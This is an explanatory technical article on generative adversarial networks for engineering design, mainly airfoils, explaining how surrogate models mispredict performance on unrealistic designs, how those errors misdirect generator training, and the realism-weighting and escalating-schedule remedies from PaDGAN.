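# Surrogate errors on unrealistic designs in generator training, and realism weighting as a remedy

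## What are the generator, the discriminator and the surrogate, and how do they work together?

A generative model learns from a collection of existing designs and produces new ones of the same kind. Engineers have trained such models on airfoils, load-bearing structures and the microstructures of materials. One common arrangement uses three neural networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into designs. The *discriminator* estimates the probability that a design is real, meaning that it came from the collection and not the generator. The *surrogate* predicts how well a design will perform, replacing the physics program (the *simulator*) that would otherwise compute this. Training uses signals from the discriminator and the surrogate to adjust the generator, with the aim of producing designs that look real and perform well. The surrogate is a weak point because it has usually been trained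 only on realistic designs, while a generator early in its training produces many unrealistic ones.

### The airfoils

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing, propeller blade or turbine blade. The UIUC Airfoil Data Site, at the University of Illinois, collects the coordinates of airfoils for everything from model aircraft to jet transports and wind turbines. It began with about 160 shapes and now holds more than 1,600.

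*Airfoil Design Parameterization and Optimization using Bézier Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chen, Chiu and Fuge, 2020) prepared these shapes for a generator by first removing outliers that looked unrealistic. It then fitted a smooth curve through each remaining outline and took 192 points along it, so that each airfoil became a list of 384 numbers. *PaDGAN* (Chen and Ahmed, 2020), which described the weakness above and proposed two fixes, followed the same procedure and expanded the nearly 1,600 airfoils to 38,802. Because the outliers were removed, a network trained on this dataset gets no examples of badly formed airfoils.

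Most lists of 384 numbers do not describe an airfoil, and a small random change to a good list usually spoils it. The generator G removes the need to search among such lists. In *MO-PaDGAN* (Chen and Ahmed, 2020), a follow-up that handles several performance measures at once, the generator takes only 15 random numbers, z, and returns a complete design x = G(z). Its last layer places the 192 points on a Bézier curve, the kind of smooth curve that drawing software uses. This guarantees little beyond smoothness, and the curve can still cross itself.

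### Training against a discriminator

The generator learns what airfoils look like through a contest with the discriminator D. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, now known as a GAN, and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Both work on the same objective, from opposite sides:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

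The first term is the average of log D(x) over real designs, and the second is the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs. Updates to the discriminator raise the sum, which pushes D(x) towards 1 on real designs and towards 0 on generated ones. Updates to the generator lower the sum, and because only the second term depends on G, they can do so only by making the generator produce designs to which the discriminator assigns a higher probability of being real.

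For any fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated designs around x. Where real designs are three times as dense as generated ones, D* is 0.75. Where the generator puts shapes that never occur in the data, it is 0. If the generator came to match the data exactly, D* would be 1/2 everywhere. D(x) is therefore not a fixed grade of how airfoil-like a shape is: it depends on what the generator currently produces, and it shifts as training goes on.

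Early in training, the generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the second term becomes almost flat. If D(x) = 0.01 for a generated shape, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw score that the discriminator converts into a probability has a size of only 0.01, so the generator barely changes. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. This raises the slope at the same point to 0.99 and leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

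### Why resemblance is not enough

This objective does not include performance. Chen and Ahmed measured an airfoil's performance by its lift-to-drag ratio, C_L/C_D, the lift coefficient divided by the drag coefficient. The ratios in their dataset cluster near 0 and near 70. A plain GAN learned to imitate both the poor airfoils near 0 and the good ones near 70, and a larger share of its designs had ratios near 0 than in the dataset.

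Discarding the poor designs before training would leave less data to learn from. Chen and Ahmed kept all the designs and added a *quality loss*, a term in the generator's loss that rewards high performance. (Their version, the DPP loss, also rewards variety within a batch of designs.) Reducing this loss by gradient descent requires the slope of performance with respect to the design, which is how much the lift-to-drag ratio would change if each surface point moved slightly.

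### What the simulator cannot supply

The airfoil studies simulate designs with XFOIL, a program by Mark Drela of MIT for designing and analysing single airfoils in subsonic flow (Drela, 1995, *XFOIL 6.5 User Primer*). It computes lift and drag for a given shape and flow condition. Chen and colleagues, for instance, ran it at a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces) of 1.8 million, a Mach number of 0.01 and an angle of attack of 0°.

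XFOIL is fast by the standards of its field. Sharpe and Hansman (2025), in *NeuralFoil*, timed 100,000 runs at 42 minutes on a laptop. Chen and Ahmed trained for 10,000 iterations with batches of 32, or about 320,000 designs. Running XFOIL on that many designs would take a little over two hours at the same rate. Solvers for the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations, a more general method, take roughly 1,000 times as long, so the same training run would last about three months.

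Slopes are the bigger obstacle, even with XFOIL. The crude way to get them is to nudge each of the 384 coordinates in turn and rerun the program, which would stretch those two hours to about five weeks. The slopes would also be unreliable. Sharpe and Hansman explain that XFOIL's output has kinks, because the equations at a point on the surface change abruptly when the flow there turns from smooth to turbulent. Gradient-based searches get stuck on these kinks. The program can also return slightly different solutions to the same problem, and sometimes returns none. Chen and Ahmed recorded a ratio of 0 for failed runs, so there is no slope to follow where runs fail.

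Some simulators provide gradients through adjoint methods, and the computation required need not grow with the number of design variables. Where these gradients are available and reliable, they remove much of the need for a surrogate. But Chen and colleagues point out that many practitioners cannot count on them, because some solvers do not calculate adjoints and the calculation can become numerically unstable in chaotic flows.

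### The surrogate and the full training step

A surrogate avoids both difficulties. Chen and Ahmed ran XFOIL on the 38,802 airfoils, scaled the results to lie between 0 and 1, and trained a residual network (a deep network with shortcut connections between layers) to predict them from the surface points. After that, XFOIL is no longer needed. The network's prediction, written q′(x), takes little compute, and because the network is differentiable, the software that trains it can also compute the slope of q′ with respect to all 384 coordinates. As an example of the speed possible, NeuralFoil, Sharpe and Hansman's neural surrogate for XFOIL, handles 100,000 cases in 1 to 12 seconds, depending on the size of the network.

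With the surrogate trained in advance, one step of the generator's training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of real airfoils and a batch of random inputs z, and generate a design from each z.
2. Update the discriminator so that it separates the two batches better.
3. Draw new random inputs and generate a new batch of designs.
4. Compute D(x) and q′(x) for each new design, and combine them into the generator's loss: the GAN term plus the quality loss, multiplied by a weight.
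5. Trace the slope of this loss back through the discriminator and the surrogate to the surface points, and from there to the generator's own parameters. Update only the generator.

The surrogate's parameters stay fixed while the generator trains. The surrogate passes gradients to the generator but does not learn from the generated designs, so any error it makes on an unusual shape at the start of training is still there at the end.

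Engineers still build systems this way. *Condition-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network for Aerodynamic Configuration Design of Commercial Aircraft* (Yu, Kou and Zhang, 2026) describes a generator and surrogates trained on the same 2,500 variants of an aircraft resembling the Cessna Citation X, each with 28 shape parameters. The quality loss penalises the gap between the lift, drag and pitching moment that a user requests and the values that the surrogates predict. Training likewise freezes the surrogates but keeps their slopes with respect to the inputs. One difference is that the discriminator gives an open-ended score instead of a probability.

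Many newer airfoil generators are diffusion models, which produce a design by removing noise in stages. *Diffusion Model Driven Airfoil Design* (2026) presents them as the state of the art. Surrogates are still used with these newer generators. *Dflow-SUR* (2025) generates airfoils with flow matching, a method related to diffusion, and searches for one with a required lift by passing gradients from its surrogate, NeuralFoil, back through the whole generating process.

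### Realistic, valid and high-performing

Three properties of a design are easy to confuse. A design is *realistic* if it resembles those in the training data. It is *valid* if the simulator can evaluate it, which for an airfoil means that the outline does not cross itself and the calculation reaches a solution. It is *high-performing* if the simulator then gives it a good score. Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) also distinguish similarity, constraints and performance in *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, a review of how researchers judge generated designs. They warn that the word "realism" can mislead, since it suggests that the dataset covers everything that could reasonably exist.

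A symmetric airfoil is realistic and valid, and many aircraft use one in the tail. But at an angle of attack of 0° it produces no lift, so its lift-to-drag ratio is zero. Small differences in shape can also have large effects. Regenwetter and colleagues show two bicycle frames that most distance measures would rate as nearly identical, but one has a break in its geometry, and their deflections under load differ by a factor of more than 100.

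Realistic shapes can also be invalid. To train NeuralFoil, Sharpe and Hansman blended and perturbed airfoils from a database of real ones and ran XFOIL on nearly eight million cases. Only 56% of the cases they generated gave a solution. Many of these cases involved extreme angles of attack, so validity depends on the flow condition as well as the shape. Chen and Ahmed scored failed runs as 0, so their performance scores alone don't distinguish an invalid airfoil from a valid one that produces no lift.

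Designs that perform well but are not realistic matter most for what follows. Chen and Ahmed built a two-dimensional test problem that has such designs. The data fill a thin ring at distances of 0.325 to 0.375 from the centre, and the peaks of the quality function lie just outside it, at 0.4. The best designs are therefore unlike any in the data, and a generator that stayed strictly inside the ring would miss them. Designers often want this novelty, so an unrealistic design is not necessarily bad, but little data supports the surrogate's prediction for it.

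### The problem and the two proposed fixes

A new generator produces mostly unrealistic shapes. A simulator could still give a rough but sensible estimate of performance for many of them, but the surrogate has no data near them. Its prediction and its slope may both be wrong, yet the training step uses them as if they were correct. Chen and Ahmed write that with inaccurate slopes, "the generator learning can go astray". The generator may move towards shapes whose performance the surrogate overestimates, or training may become unstable.

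Chen and Ahmed proposed two changes. The first, which they called "realisticity weighted quality", multiplies the surrogate's prediction by the discriminator's output D(x), the *realism weight*, so that predicted performance counts for less when a design looks less real. The second is an *escalating schedule*, in which the weight of the quality loss starts at zero and rises during training, so that the generator can learn what an airfoil looks like before predicted performance counts for much. They presented both as heuristics, needed only when the source of the performance estimates is unreliable on unrealistic designs.

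## Why is a surrogate unreliable on designs unlike its training data?

Engineers train a surrogate by adjusting a network's parameters until its predictions match the simulator's results on a fixed set of designs. This procedure doesn't check predictions for any other designs. Far from the training data, the predictions depend on the form of the network and how its training happened to go, and they can be badly wrong. The slopes of the predictions, which the generator follows, are less certain still, sometimes even close to the data.

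### What the training data determine

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual fitting step for offline optimisation, the search for good designs using only a fixed dataset and a surrogate fitted to it. Given m designs x_i with known performances y_i, and squared error as the measure of fit, training chooses the parameters θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q'_\theta(x_i)-y_i\right)^2+\Omega(\theta)$$

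The first term is the average squared error on the dataset, and Ω is a penalty on complicated models, so no design outside the dataset appears in the formula. Adding to q′ any function that equals zero at every training design leaves the first term unchanged but can shift predictions elsewhere by any amount. The penalty, the network's architecture and its starting parameters determine which of these equally good fits training produces, usually a smooth one. Smoothness is a sensible guess between two neighbouring data points because the values on both sides limit how the function can behave between them, but beyond the outermost data point there is a limit on one side only.

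Matching the values constrains the slopes even less. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x) to a surrogate changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

The training data also don't determine the surrogate's slope in directions where the data do not vary. Suppose a design has two coordinates and every training design has x₂ = 0. The surrogates x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then fit equally well, though their slopes in the x₂ direction are 0 and 5. Airfoils are a milder case, since realistic ones vary in far fewer than 384 independent ways. For example, the data contain almost no cases of one surface point moving out of line with its neighbours, so they barely constrain the surrogate's slope for that change. A Bézier output layer protects the generator from the errors associated with the roughest shape changes.

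*Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) reports that a surrogate's gradient error grows significantly when training data are scarce. It argues that a surrogate meant for gradient-based search should prioritize matching the true gradients over matching values.

A surrogate's errors can also look small yet exceed the differences between designs that a slope should capture. In *KPI-Conditioned Generative Design of Automotive Hood Inner Panels* (2026), a surrogate for the inner panels of car hoods had test errors of 7.34% for stress, 5.70% for deflection and 1.96% for mass. The panels came in families of similar designs, and in most families the surrogate's error was larger than the whole spread of performance. Such a surrogate cannot reliably rank two panels from the same family, and following a slope requires nearly the same ability.

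### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the true quality of a design x is x − x², the training designs lie evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the surrogate is a straight line. The least-squares line is 0.5x + 0.042.

| x | True quality | Predicted quality | True slope | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −1 | 0.5 |
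| 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.79 | −2 | 0.5 |

The line fits the data well, with a largest error of about 0.042, and accounts for 94% of the variance in quality. At x = 1.5, it predicts 0.79 when the true value is −0.75, an error 37 times as large. Its slope there also has the wrong sign, +0.5 instead of −2. True quality peaks at x = 0.5, where the data stop, but a search that follows the line keeps moving right because the line predicts steady improvement. Even on the data, the line's slope is off by 0.5 at both ends of the interval.

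More data between 0 and 0.5 would not help, because even a million points would give the same line. A quadratic surrogate would match the true quality everywhere, but only because the true function is quadratic. If quality followed x − x² up to 0.5 and some other curve after that, the quadratic would fit the data perfectly and still be wrong at 1.5.

### Why a held-out test misses the error

The standard check on a surrogate is to set some designs aside before training and measure the error on them afterwards. If the split is random, the held-out designs come from the same distribution as the training designs, so the test estimates

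$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}\left[(q'(x)-q(x))^2\right]$$

where q(x) is the true quality. For training a generator, the error that matters is the same average taken over the generator's own designs, with p_g in place of p_data. Where the generator puts designs that the data never include, the first average can be zero while the second is as large as one likes. In the example above, fresh test points between 0 and 0.5 would never show an error above 0.042.

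Some random splits test even less than this. The airfoil data in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) consist of 99,569 flow cases, each a shape at a particular speed, angle and Reynolds number. A random split by case puts 9,957 of them in the validation set, and the same shape can appear in both the training and validation sets. Validation then partly measures the surrogate's accuracy under new conditions on shapes it was trained on. The study therefore adds a separate test set of shapes from the intermediate steps of optimisation runs.

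*Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction* (2026) notes that most flow-field surrogates are tested only on in-distribution cases, and it builds a harder test. An optimiser starts from a standard airfoil, the RAE2822, and uses a full flow solver to reduce its average drag across six Mach numbers from 0.71 to 0.76, within limits on area and thickness. The test set includes every candidate shape from this search. Many of them fall outside the training distribution, despite the ordinary starting point and the limits on shape. An ordinary search for better performance can therefore produce unfamiliar designs, just as an untrained generator can.

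A held-out test is more informative when the data fill the region from which the generated designs will come. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?*, Krüger, Materne and colleagues (2026) studied gas turbine combustors described by six parameters. One simulation takes about 96 core hours, so they trained surrogates on 1,000 simulated combustors, tested them on another 295, and used the surrogates to judge all the generated designs. This was partly justified, because Latin hypercube sampling spreads the data evenly across each parameter's range and the output layer of their GAN keeps the continuous parameters within those ranges.

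Even so, the generators' scores measure agreement with the surrogate. The best generator missed its targets for how unevenly fuel and air mix by 0.0029 on average. The surrogate's average error on that measure, compared with the simulator, was 0.0131. A combustor built to one of these designs could therefore miss its target by several times the reported amount.

Another substitute for simulation is to compare the predictions of several surrogates. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) re-evaluated generated airfoils with nine independently trained surrogates. The competing methods ranked in the same order under all nine, though one method's error ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0064 depending on the surrogate. This is reasonable evidence that the ranking does not depend on one network's quirks, but weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because surrogates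 trained on the same data can share the same error. For example, nine straight lines fitted to different samples between 0 and 0.5 would all predict about 0.79 at x = 1.5.

### How large the errors get where data are rare

A dataset can have sparse regions inside it as well as empty space around it. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, measured this for molecules. Their surrogate predicted penalised logP, a score that rewards molecules for preferring oil to water and being easy to synthesise, and penalises ring structures. Few molecules in the dataset had rings.

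| Dataset molecules | Share of dataset | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 4.6 |
| With at least one ring | 6.7% | 16.5 |
| With at least two rings | 2.7% | 25.5 |

For scale, the best score in the dataset was 11.3. The overall error of 4.6 is not close to the error for either group. The table implies that molecules without rings have an error of only about 2, while the 6.7% with rings account for more than four-fifths of the total squared error. An average over the dataset is a poor guide to errors on rare designs, because those designs have little weight in it. When Yao and colleagues ran an ordinary optimiser against this surrogate, without their method's added constraint, the molecule it proposed had two rings and scored poorly.

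They hypothesise that the surrogate predicts molecules with rings poorly because its training data contained few of them, but the figures do not prove this. The score penalises rings directly, so molecules with rings may be harder to predict even with plenty of data. The surrogate also worked from a compressed encoding of each molecule, which may represent rare structures badly.

*Range-GAN* (Chen, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari, 2021) provides a comparison for generated designs. Its generator produces three-dimensional aeroplane shapes, and the user requests a range for one of their properties. During training, a surrogate, called the estimator in the paper, predicts the property and steers the generator towards that range. The two properties were the aeroplane's volume and its aspect ratio, defined here as the ratio of fuselage length to wingspan. Both can be calculated directly from the geometry,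 so finding their true values requires no flow simulation. For ranges covering a tenth of the full scale, these shares of shapes met the request:

| Property | Judged by the estimator | Measured on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 91.3% | 58.2% |
| Aspect ratio | 87.2% | 67.5% |

According to the estimator, fewer than one shape in ten missed the requested volume, but measurement showed that about four in ten did. The measured success rate also varied much more between requested ranges, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for volume, compared with 3 for the estimated rate. Results were worst at the high end of both scales, where the dataset has few aeroplanes. Retraining the estimator with more examples from the sparse regions narrowed the gap between the estimated and measured rates, which suggests that a lack of data caused much of it.

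The comparison is not exact, because the estimator's figures come from 2,000 samples at each of 100 requested ranges, while the measured figures come from 50 samples at each of 50 ranges. The measured figures also include any error from turning the generator's output into a solid shape. Neither difference seems likely to explain a gap of 33 percentage points.

### Recent checks on generated designs

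Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared surrogates with simulators on designs from a generator or an optimiser, and some surrogates did well. Yu and colleagues re-evaluated their generated aircraft with VSPAERO, the program that had supplied the training data. In three of four test conditions, every surrogate prediction of lift, drag and pitching moment was within 5% of VSPAERO's result. In one of these three, the requested combination of performance and wing shape was outside the training data. In the fourth condition, the requests covered the whole range of possibilities, and the drag error was below 10% for 92.0% of the designs. As in the combustor study, Latin hypercube sampling had spread the training data over the allowed range of every parameter.

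NeuralFoil was also reliable in *ShapeBench* (2026), where several optimisers used it to minimise an airfoil's drag over a set of flow conditions and XFOIL then re-evaluated the best designs. For the four best-performing optimisers, the two programs agreed to within 0.50% and ranked the designs in the same order. Sharpe and Hansman had already concluded from their own tests that optimisers do not readily exploit NeuralFoil's errors. Its large training set of deliberately varied airfoils helps explain this. The network also has some physics built in and estimates how trustworthy each prediction is. That estimate is not a complete safeguard, because *ShapeBench* also discusses designs that exploit the surrogate's confidence in a task with a single flow condition.

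In *EngiBench*, a collection of engineering design problems with their simulators, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) used surrogates to find the best trade-offs between competing goals in a power circuit. The trade-offs looked very different when the circuit simulator evaluated the same designs.

Distance from the data explains part of this variation. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) generated laser pulses for compressing fusion fuel and found only a modest correlation between the surrogate-based error and a pulse's distance from the training set. But the generated pulses were, on average, slightly closer to the training data than the held-out pulses. The finding is therefore reassuring for that generator but provides little evidence about one whose designs lie far from the data. A surrogate can also be wrong about designs close to the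 data. For example, a smooth surrogate trained on intact bicycle frames would probably give much the same score to a near-copy with a break in it.

### Why a crude simulator can be safer

Chen and Ahmed's warning does not apply to a simulator, even a crude one, that gives reasonable estimates for every design. A simulator applies the same equations to every shape, familiar or not. Its errors come from the physics it leaves out, and they need not grow as designs become less familiar.

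In the one-dimensional example, a crude simulator that returned 0.8(x − x²) would be 20% off everywhere. Between 0 and 0.5, its largest error would be 0.05, slightly worse than the straight line's. But at x = 1.5 it would return −0.6 with a slope of −1.6, and a search that follows this slope would turn back towards the good designs.

Yu and colleagues give a real example of a model whose values are inaccurate but whose trends are still usable. They compared VSPAERO, which uses a simplified model of lifting surfaces, with a much more detailed flow simulation of one aircraft at angles of attack from 0° to 4°. Lift agreed to within 10% on average. Drag differed more, but it changed with angle in the same way in both programs. The aircraft was an ordinary one from their dataset, so the comparison does not test the simplified model on strange shapes.

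Simulators also have limits. Their equations rest on assumptions that a strange shape can violate, and for some shapes they return no result. Felten and colleagues found that the simulation failed for 30.4% of the airfoils generated by a plain GAN, 3.4% of those from a diffusion model and 1.4% of those from a GAN with a Bézier output layer. Chen and Ahmed assign a score of zero when an XFOIL run fails. This is cautious for a broken shape, because the generator gets no credit for it, but wrong for a good airfoil on which the calculation happened not to converge. If such zeros enter a surrogate's training data, the surrogate has to fit a sudden drop in quality beside designs that perform well, and a smooth network will tend to lower its predictions for those designs too.

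## How do the surrogate's errors reach the generator and destabilise its training?

The surrogate affects the generator only through the quality loss. An error in its slope sends the generator's updates in the wrong direction, and an error in its value makes them too large or too small. Early in training, most generated designs are unrealistic, and the surrogate's slopes for them are close to arbitrary. Later, the generator produces mostly realistic designs but drifts towards those whose quality the surrogate overestimates. This section describes training without the two fixes, so the quality q(x) in the loss is the surrogate's prediction q′(x).

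### From the quality loss to the generator's parameters

Suppose a training step generates a batch B of designs, x_j = G(z_j), and θ_i is one of the generator's parameters. Chen and Ahmed use the chain rule to find how the quality loss changes with that parameter:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{|B|}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q(x_j)}\,\frac{dq(x_j)}{dx_j}+\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}\right)\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

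- ∂𝓛/∂q(x_j) is a single number: how strongly the loss responds to the quality of design j.
- dq(x_j)/dx_j is the slope of quality with respect to the design. For an airfoil it has 384 components, one per coordinate.
- ∂𝓛/∂x_j covers any direct effect of the design on the loss. In PaDGAN this is the reward for variety.
- ∂x_j/∂θ_i is how the design changes when the parameter changes. The generator's own network supplies this exactly.

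The surrogate supplies the slope dq/dx, which sets the direction in which the quality loss pushes each surface point. The surrogate's predicted quality matters only through ∂𝓛/∂q, which scales the push. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a thicker airfoil would perform better, the remaining factors in the gradient turn that error into a parameter change that makes the generated airfoils thicker.

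All the designs in a batch share the same generator parameters, so a wrong slope at one design changes the other designs too. Because the surrogate stays fixed, this error does not average out over many steps the way random variation between batches tends to.

Other quality losses reach the generator by the same path, but the first factor is different. In the target-matching loss that Yu and colleagues use, for example, this factor has a constant size, and its sign depends on whether the prediction is above or below the requested value.

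### The DPP loss

PaDGAN's quality loss uses a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability model from quantum physics that favours sets of items that differ from one another. It needs a measure of similarity between designs, and Chen and Ahmed use k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−½‖x_i − x_j‖²). This equals 1 for identical designs and approaches 0 for very different ones. They combine similarity and quality in a matrix with one row and one column per design in the batch:

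$$L_B(i,j)=k(x_i,x_j)\,\big(q(x_i)\,q(x_j)\big)^{\gamma_0}$$

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{PaD}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\log\det L_B$$

and the generator's full objective is the GAN term plus γ₁ times this loss. The exponent γ₀ sets the importance of quality relative to variety, and γ₁ sets the weight of the two together.

For two designs with similarity s, the determinant is (q₁q₂)^(2γ₀) × (1 − s²). It rises when either design improves or when the designs become less alike, and it is zero if they are identical.

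The same separation holds for any batch. Let K be the matrix of similarities alone, and let Q be a diagonal matrix with the entries q(x_i)^γ₀. Then L_B = QKQ. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

$$\log\det L_B=\log\det K+2\gamma_0\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\log q(x_i)$$

The first term rewards variety and does not involve the surrogate. The second rewards quality and scores each design separately, so a wrong prediction for one airfoil does not change the quality reward for another.

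The total weight on the average log quality is 2γ₀γ₁. PaDGAN used γ₀ = 2 and γ₁ = 0.2 for airfoils, which gives 0.8. In MO-PaDGAN, Chen and Ahmed raised γ₀ to 5 and kept γ₁ at 0.2, which gives 2. Comparing the strength of the quality loss between studies therefore requires both γ₀ and γ₁.

### Which designs get the strongest push

Differentiating the quality term shows that it pushes each design x_j in the direction

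$$\frac{2\gamma_0\gamma_1}{|B|}\,\frac{\nabla q(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

For a given slope, the push is strongest where predicted quality is lowest. If the size of the slope is 0.1, the size of the ratio ∇q/q is 0.125 at a predicted quality of 0.8 and 5 at a predicted quality of 0.02. This is because the logarithm measures proportional improvement, so raising a design from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. That is a sensible way to improve poor designs when the predictions are accurate, but a prediction that is far too low magnifies a slope that may also be wrong.

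In MO-PaDGAN, the surrogate's last layer limits the magnification. This layer is a sigmoid, which maps the network's raw output u to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of q′ is then q′(1 − q′)∇u, and dividing by q′ leaves (1 − q′)∇u. A prediction close to zero therefore cannot make the push grow without limit, although the multiplier on ∇u is still largest there. The table compares this multiplier with the one for a *linear* quality loss, which rewards the average of q′ directly.

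| Predicted quality q′ | Multiplier on ∇u, DPP loss | Multiplier on ∇u, linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A linear loss produces almost no gradient for a design with a predicted quality of 0.02, while the DPP loss produces a gradient close to its maximum. The two losses produce similar gradients for designs with high predicted quality.

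The surrogate has no data on unrealistic designs, so it can predict high quality for them. If it predicts a quality of 0.9 for a self-crossing outline, the quality loss does little to change the outline, and only the discriminator's gradient and the variety term can change it much.

### Early in training: slopes with no useful direction

How much the surrogate's unreliable slope matters early in training depends partly on the GAN loss. For a design with D(x) = 0.01 and q′(x) = 0.02, the original loss, log(1 − D), has a slope of size 0.01 with respect to the discriminator's raw score. If the surrogate ends in a sigmoid, PaDGAN's airfoil settings give the quality term a slope of size 0.8 × 0.98, or about 0.78, with respect to the surrogate's raw output. If the two raw outputs are about equally sensitive to shape, the quality term's gradient is nearly 80 times the discriminator's at the stage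 when the surrogate is least reliable. With the alternative loss, which maximises log D, the discriminator's slope is 0.99 and the two gradients are roughly balanced. A PaDGAN trained with the original loss should therefore be much more vulnerable to early surrogate errors.

A slope unrelated to the true one points uphill only about half the time. In *Learning While Searching*, Obeed and Jian (2026) measured how this affects a network trained through a surrogate. Their design network receives a desired response, such as a filter's frequency curve, and proposes a design with 15 parameters. A simulator evaluates the proposal, and the surrogate then provides the gradient that updates the design network. The benchmark simulators were differentiable, so Obeed and Jian could compare the surrogate's gradients with the true ones, which they did not use in training.

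With periodic retraining on all the simulated designs, a small step along the surrogate's gradient reduced the true error at 92% of the points checked on one benchmark and 79% on another. Correcting the surrogate only at the latest proposed design fitted its value there but not its slope, and a small step then reduced the true error at 47% of the points on both benchmarks, no better than chance.

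Progress nearly stopped as a result. In a further test on the first benchmark, leaving out the retraining made the median final error 442 times higher. The method also makes random changes to the best design so far on a fixed schedule, and these produced 87% of the improvement that still occurred. On another benchmark, the same omission made the final error only 2.1 times higher, so the damage varies greatly with the problem.

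The results show that the network can learn almost nothing from a surrogate even when the surrogate's value at the current design is nearly right. They do not demonstrate instability in a GAN, because this system has no discriminator and works on one target at a time.

In a GAN, the surrogate's arbitrary slopes can also undo useful learning. The discriminator's gradient helps a new generator move towards real designs, but the quality gradient also moves it in unrelated directions. Some of these errors cancel across a batch, but designs of similar shape are likely to have similar errors, which do not cancel. If the errors move the batch further from the data, the discriminator classifies it as fake with more confidence. Under the original GAN loss, this flattens the discriminator's gradient further, and the generator may take a long time to recover. Chen and Ahmed suggest early misguidance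 as an explanation for unstable training but do not measure its effect.

### Late in training: selection for overestimates

Once most generated designs are realistic, the surrogate's errors are smaller, and they may even average zero. Optimisation still favours overestimates. Write the prediction as true quality plus an error, q′(x) = q(x) + e(x). Let x* be the design with the highest true quality and x̂ the design with the highest prediction. By definition q′(x̂) is at least q′(x*), and rearranging gives

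$$e(\hat{x})-e(x^*)\;\ge\;q(x^*)-q(\hat{x})\;\ge\;0$$

The error at the chosen design is therefore never lower than the error at the best design, x*. If many surrogates were trained on different samples of data and their errors at x* averaged zero, the average overestimate at the chosen designs would be at least as large as the average true quality lost by choosing them instead of x*.

For example, suppose every design has a true quality of 0.5 and the surrogate predicts either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average error is zero for a design picked at random. If we instead pick whichever of two designs has the higher predicted quality, the average error is +0.05, because the chance that at least one is overestimated is three in four. If we pick the highest of ten, it is almost +0.1.

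Selection also favours regions where errors are large. Suppose the surrogate's errors are normally distributed and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for 1,000 familiar designs and 0.1 for 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The largest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. If every design has a true quality of 0.5, the highest predicted quality is about 0.56 among the familiar designs and about 0.82 among the unfamiliar ones. Even if the unfamiliar designs had a true quality of only 0.3, their highest predicted quality would be about 0.62, still above that of the familiar designs. A search can thus end up among unfamiliar designs even though the surrogate has no bias in their favour.

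Gradient descent gives the same result without comparing designs one by one. Suppose true quality is 1 − x² for designs between −1 and 1, and the surrogate's error is 0.2x, which averages zero over that range. Predicted quality peaks at x = 0.1, where the error is +0.02. If the error were −0.2x, the peak would be at x = −0.1, and the error there would again be +0.02. The true slope is almost zero near the true peak, so even a small slope error determines which direction the generator moves.

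*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, calls this kind of outcome "objective (or reward) hacking", which can occur when gradient ascent enters regions where the surrogate extrapolates. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that these methods depend critically on whether the surrogate is reliable for the designs the search visits.

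This failure can occur without gradients. The misleading power-circuit trade-offs that Felten and colleagues reported came from NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly selects and recombines the best designs without using gradients. Tuning the surrogates carefully and using ensembles to reduce random error did not prevent the problem.

The risk extends beyond GANs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems*, used diffusion and flow-matching models to design car tailgates. They warn that overly strong guidance from a surrogate may drive designs into sparsely sampled regions, where the surrogate's error can grow. However, all the candidates they selected for checking could be rebuilt in the original design software and analysed, and one compromise design reduced mass by 7.1% and maximum displacement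 by 29.4% relative to the existing tailgate. Each design had only 13 parameters, which the training data sampled systematically, so the search had fewer sparsely sampled regions to enter than a search over 384 coordinates would.

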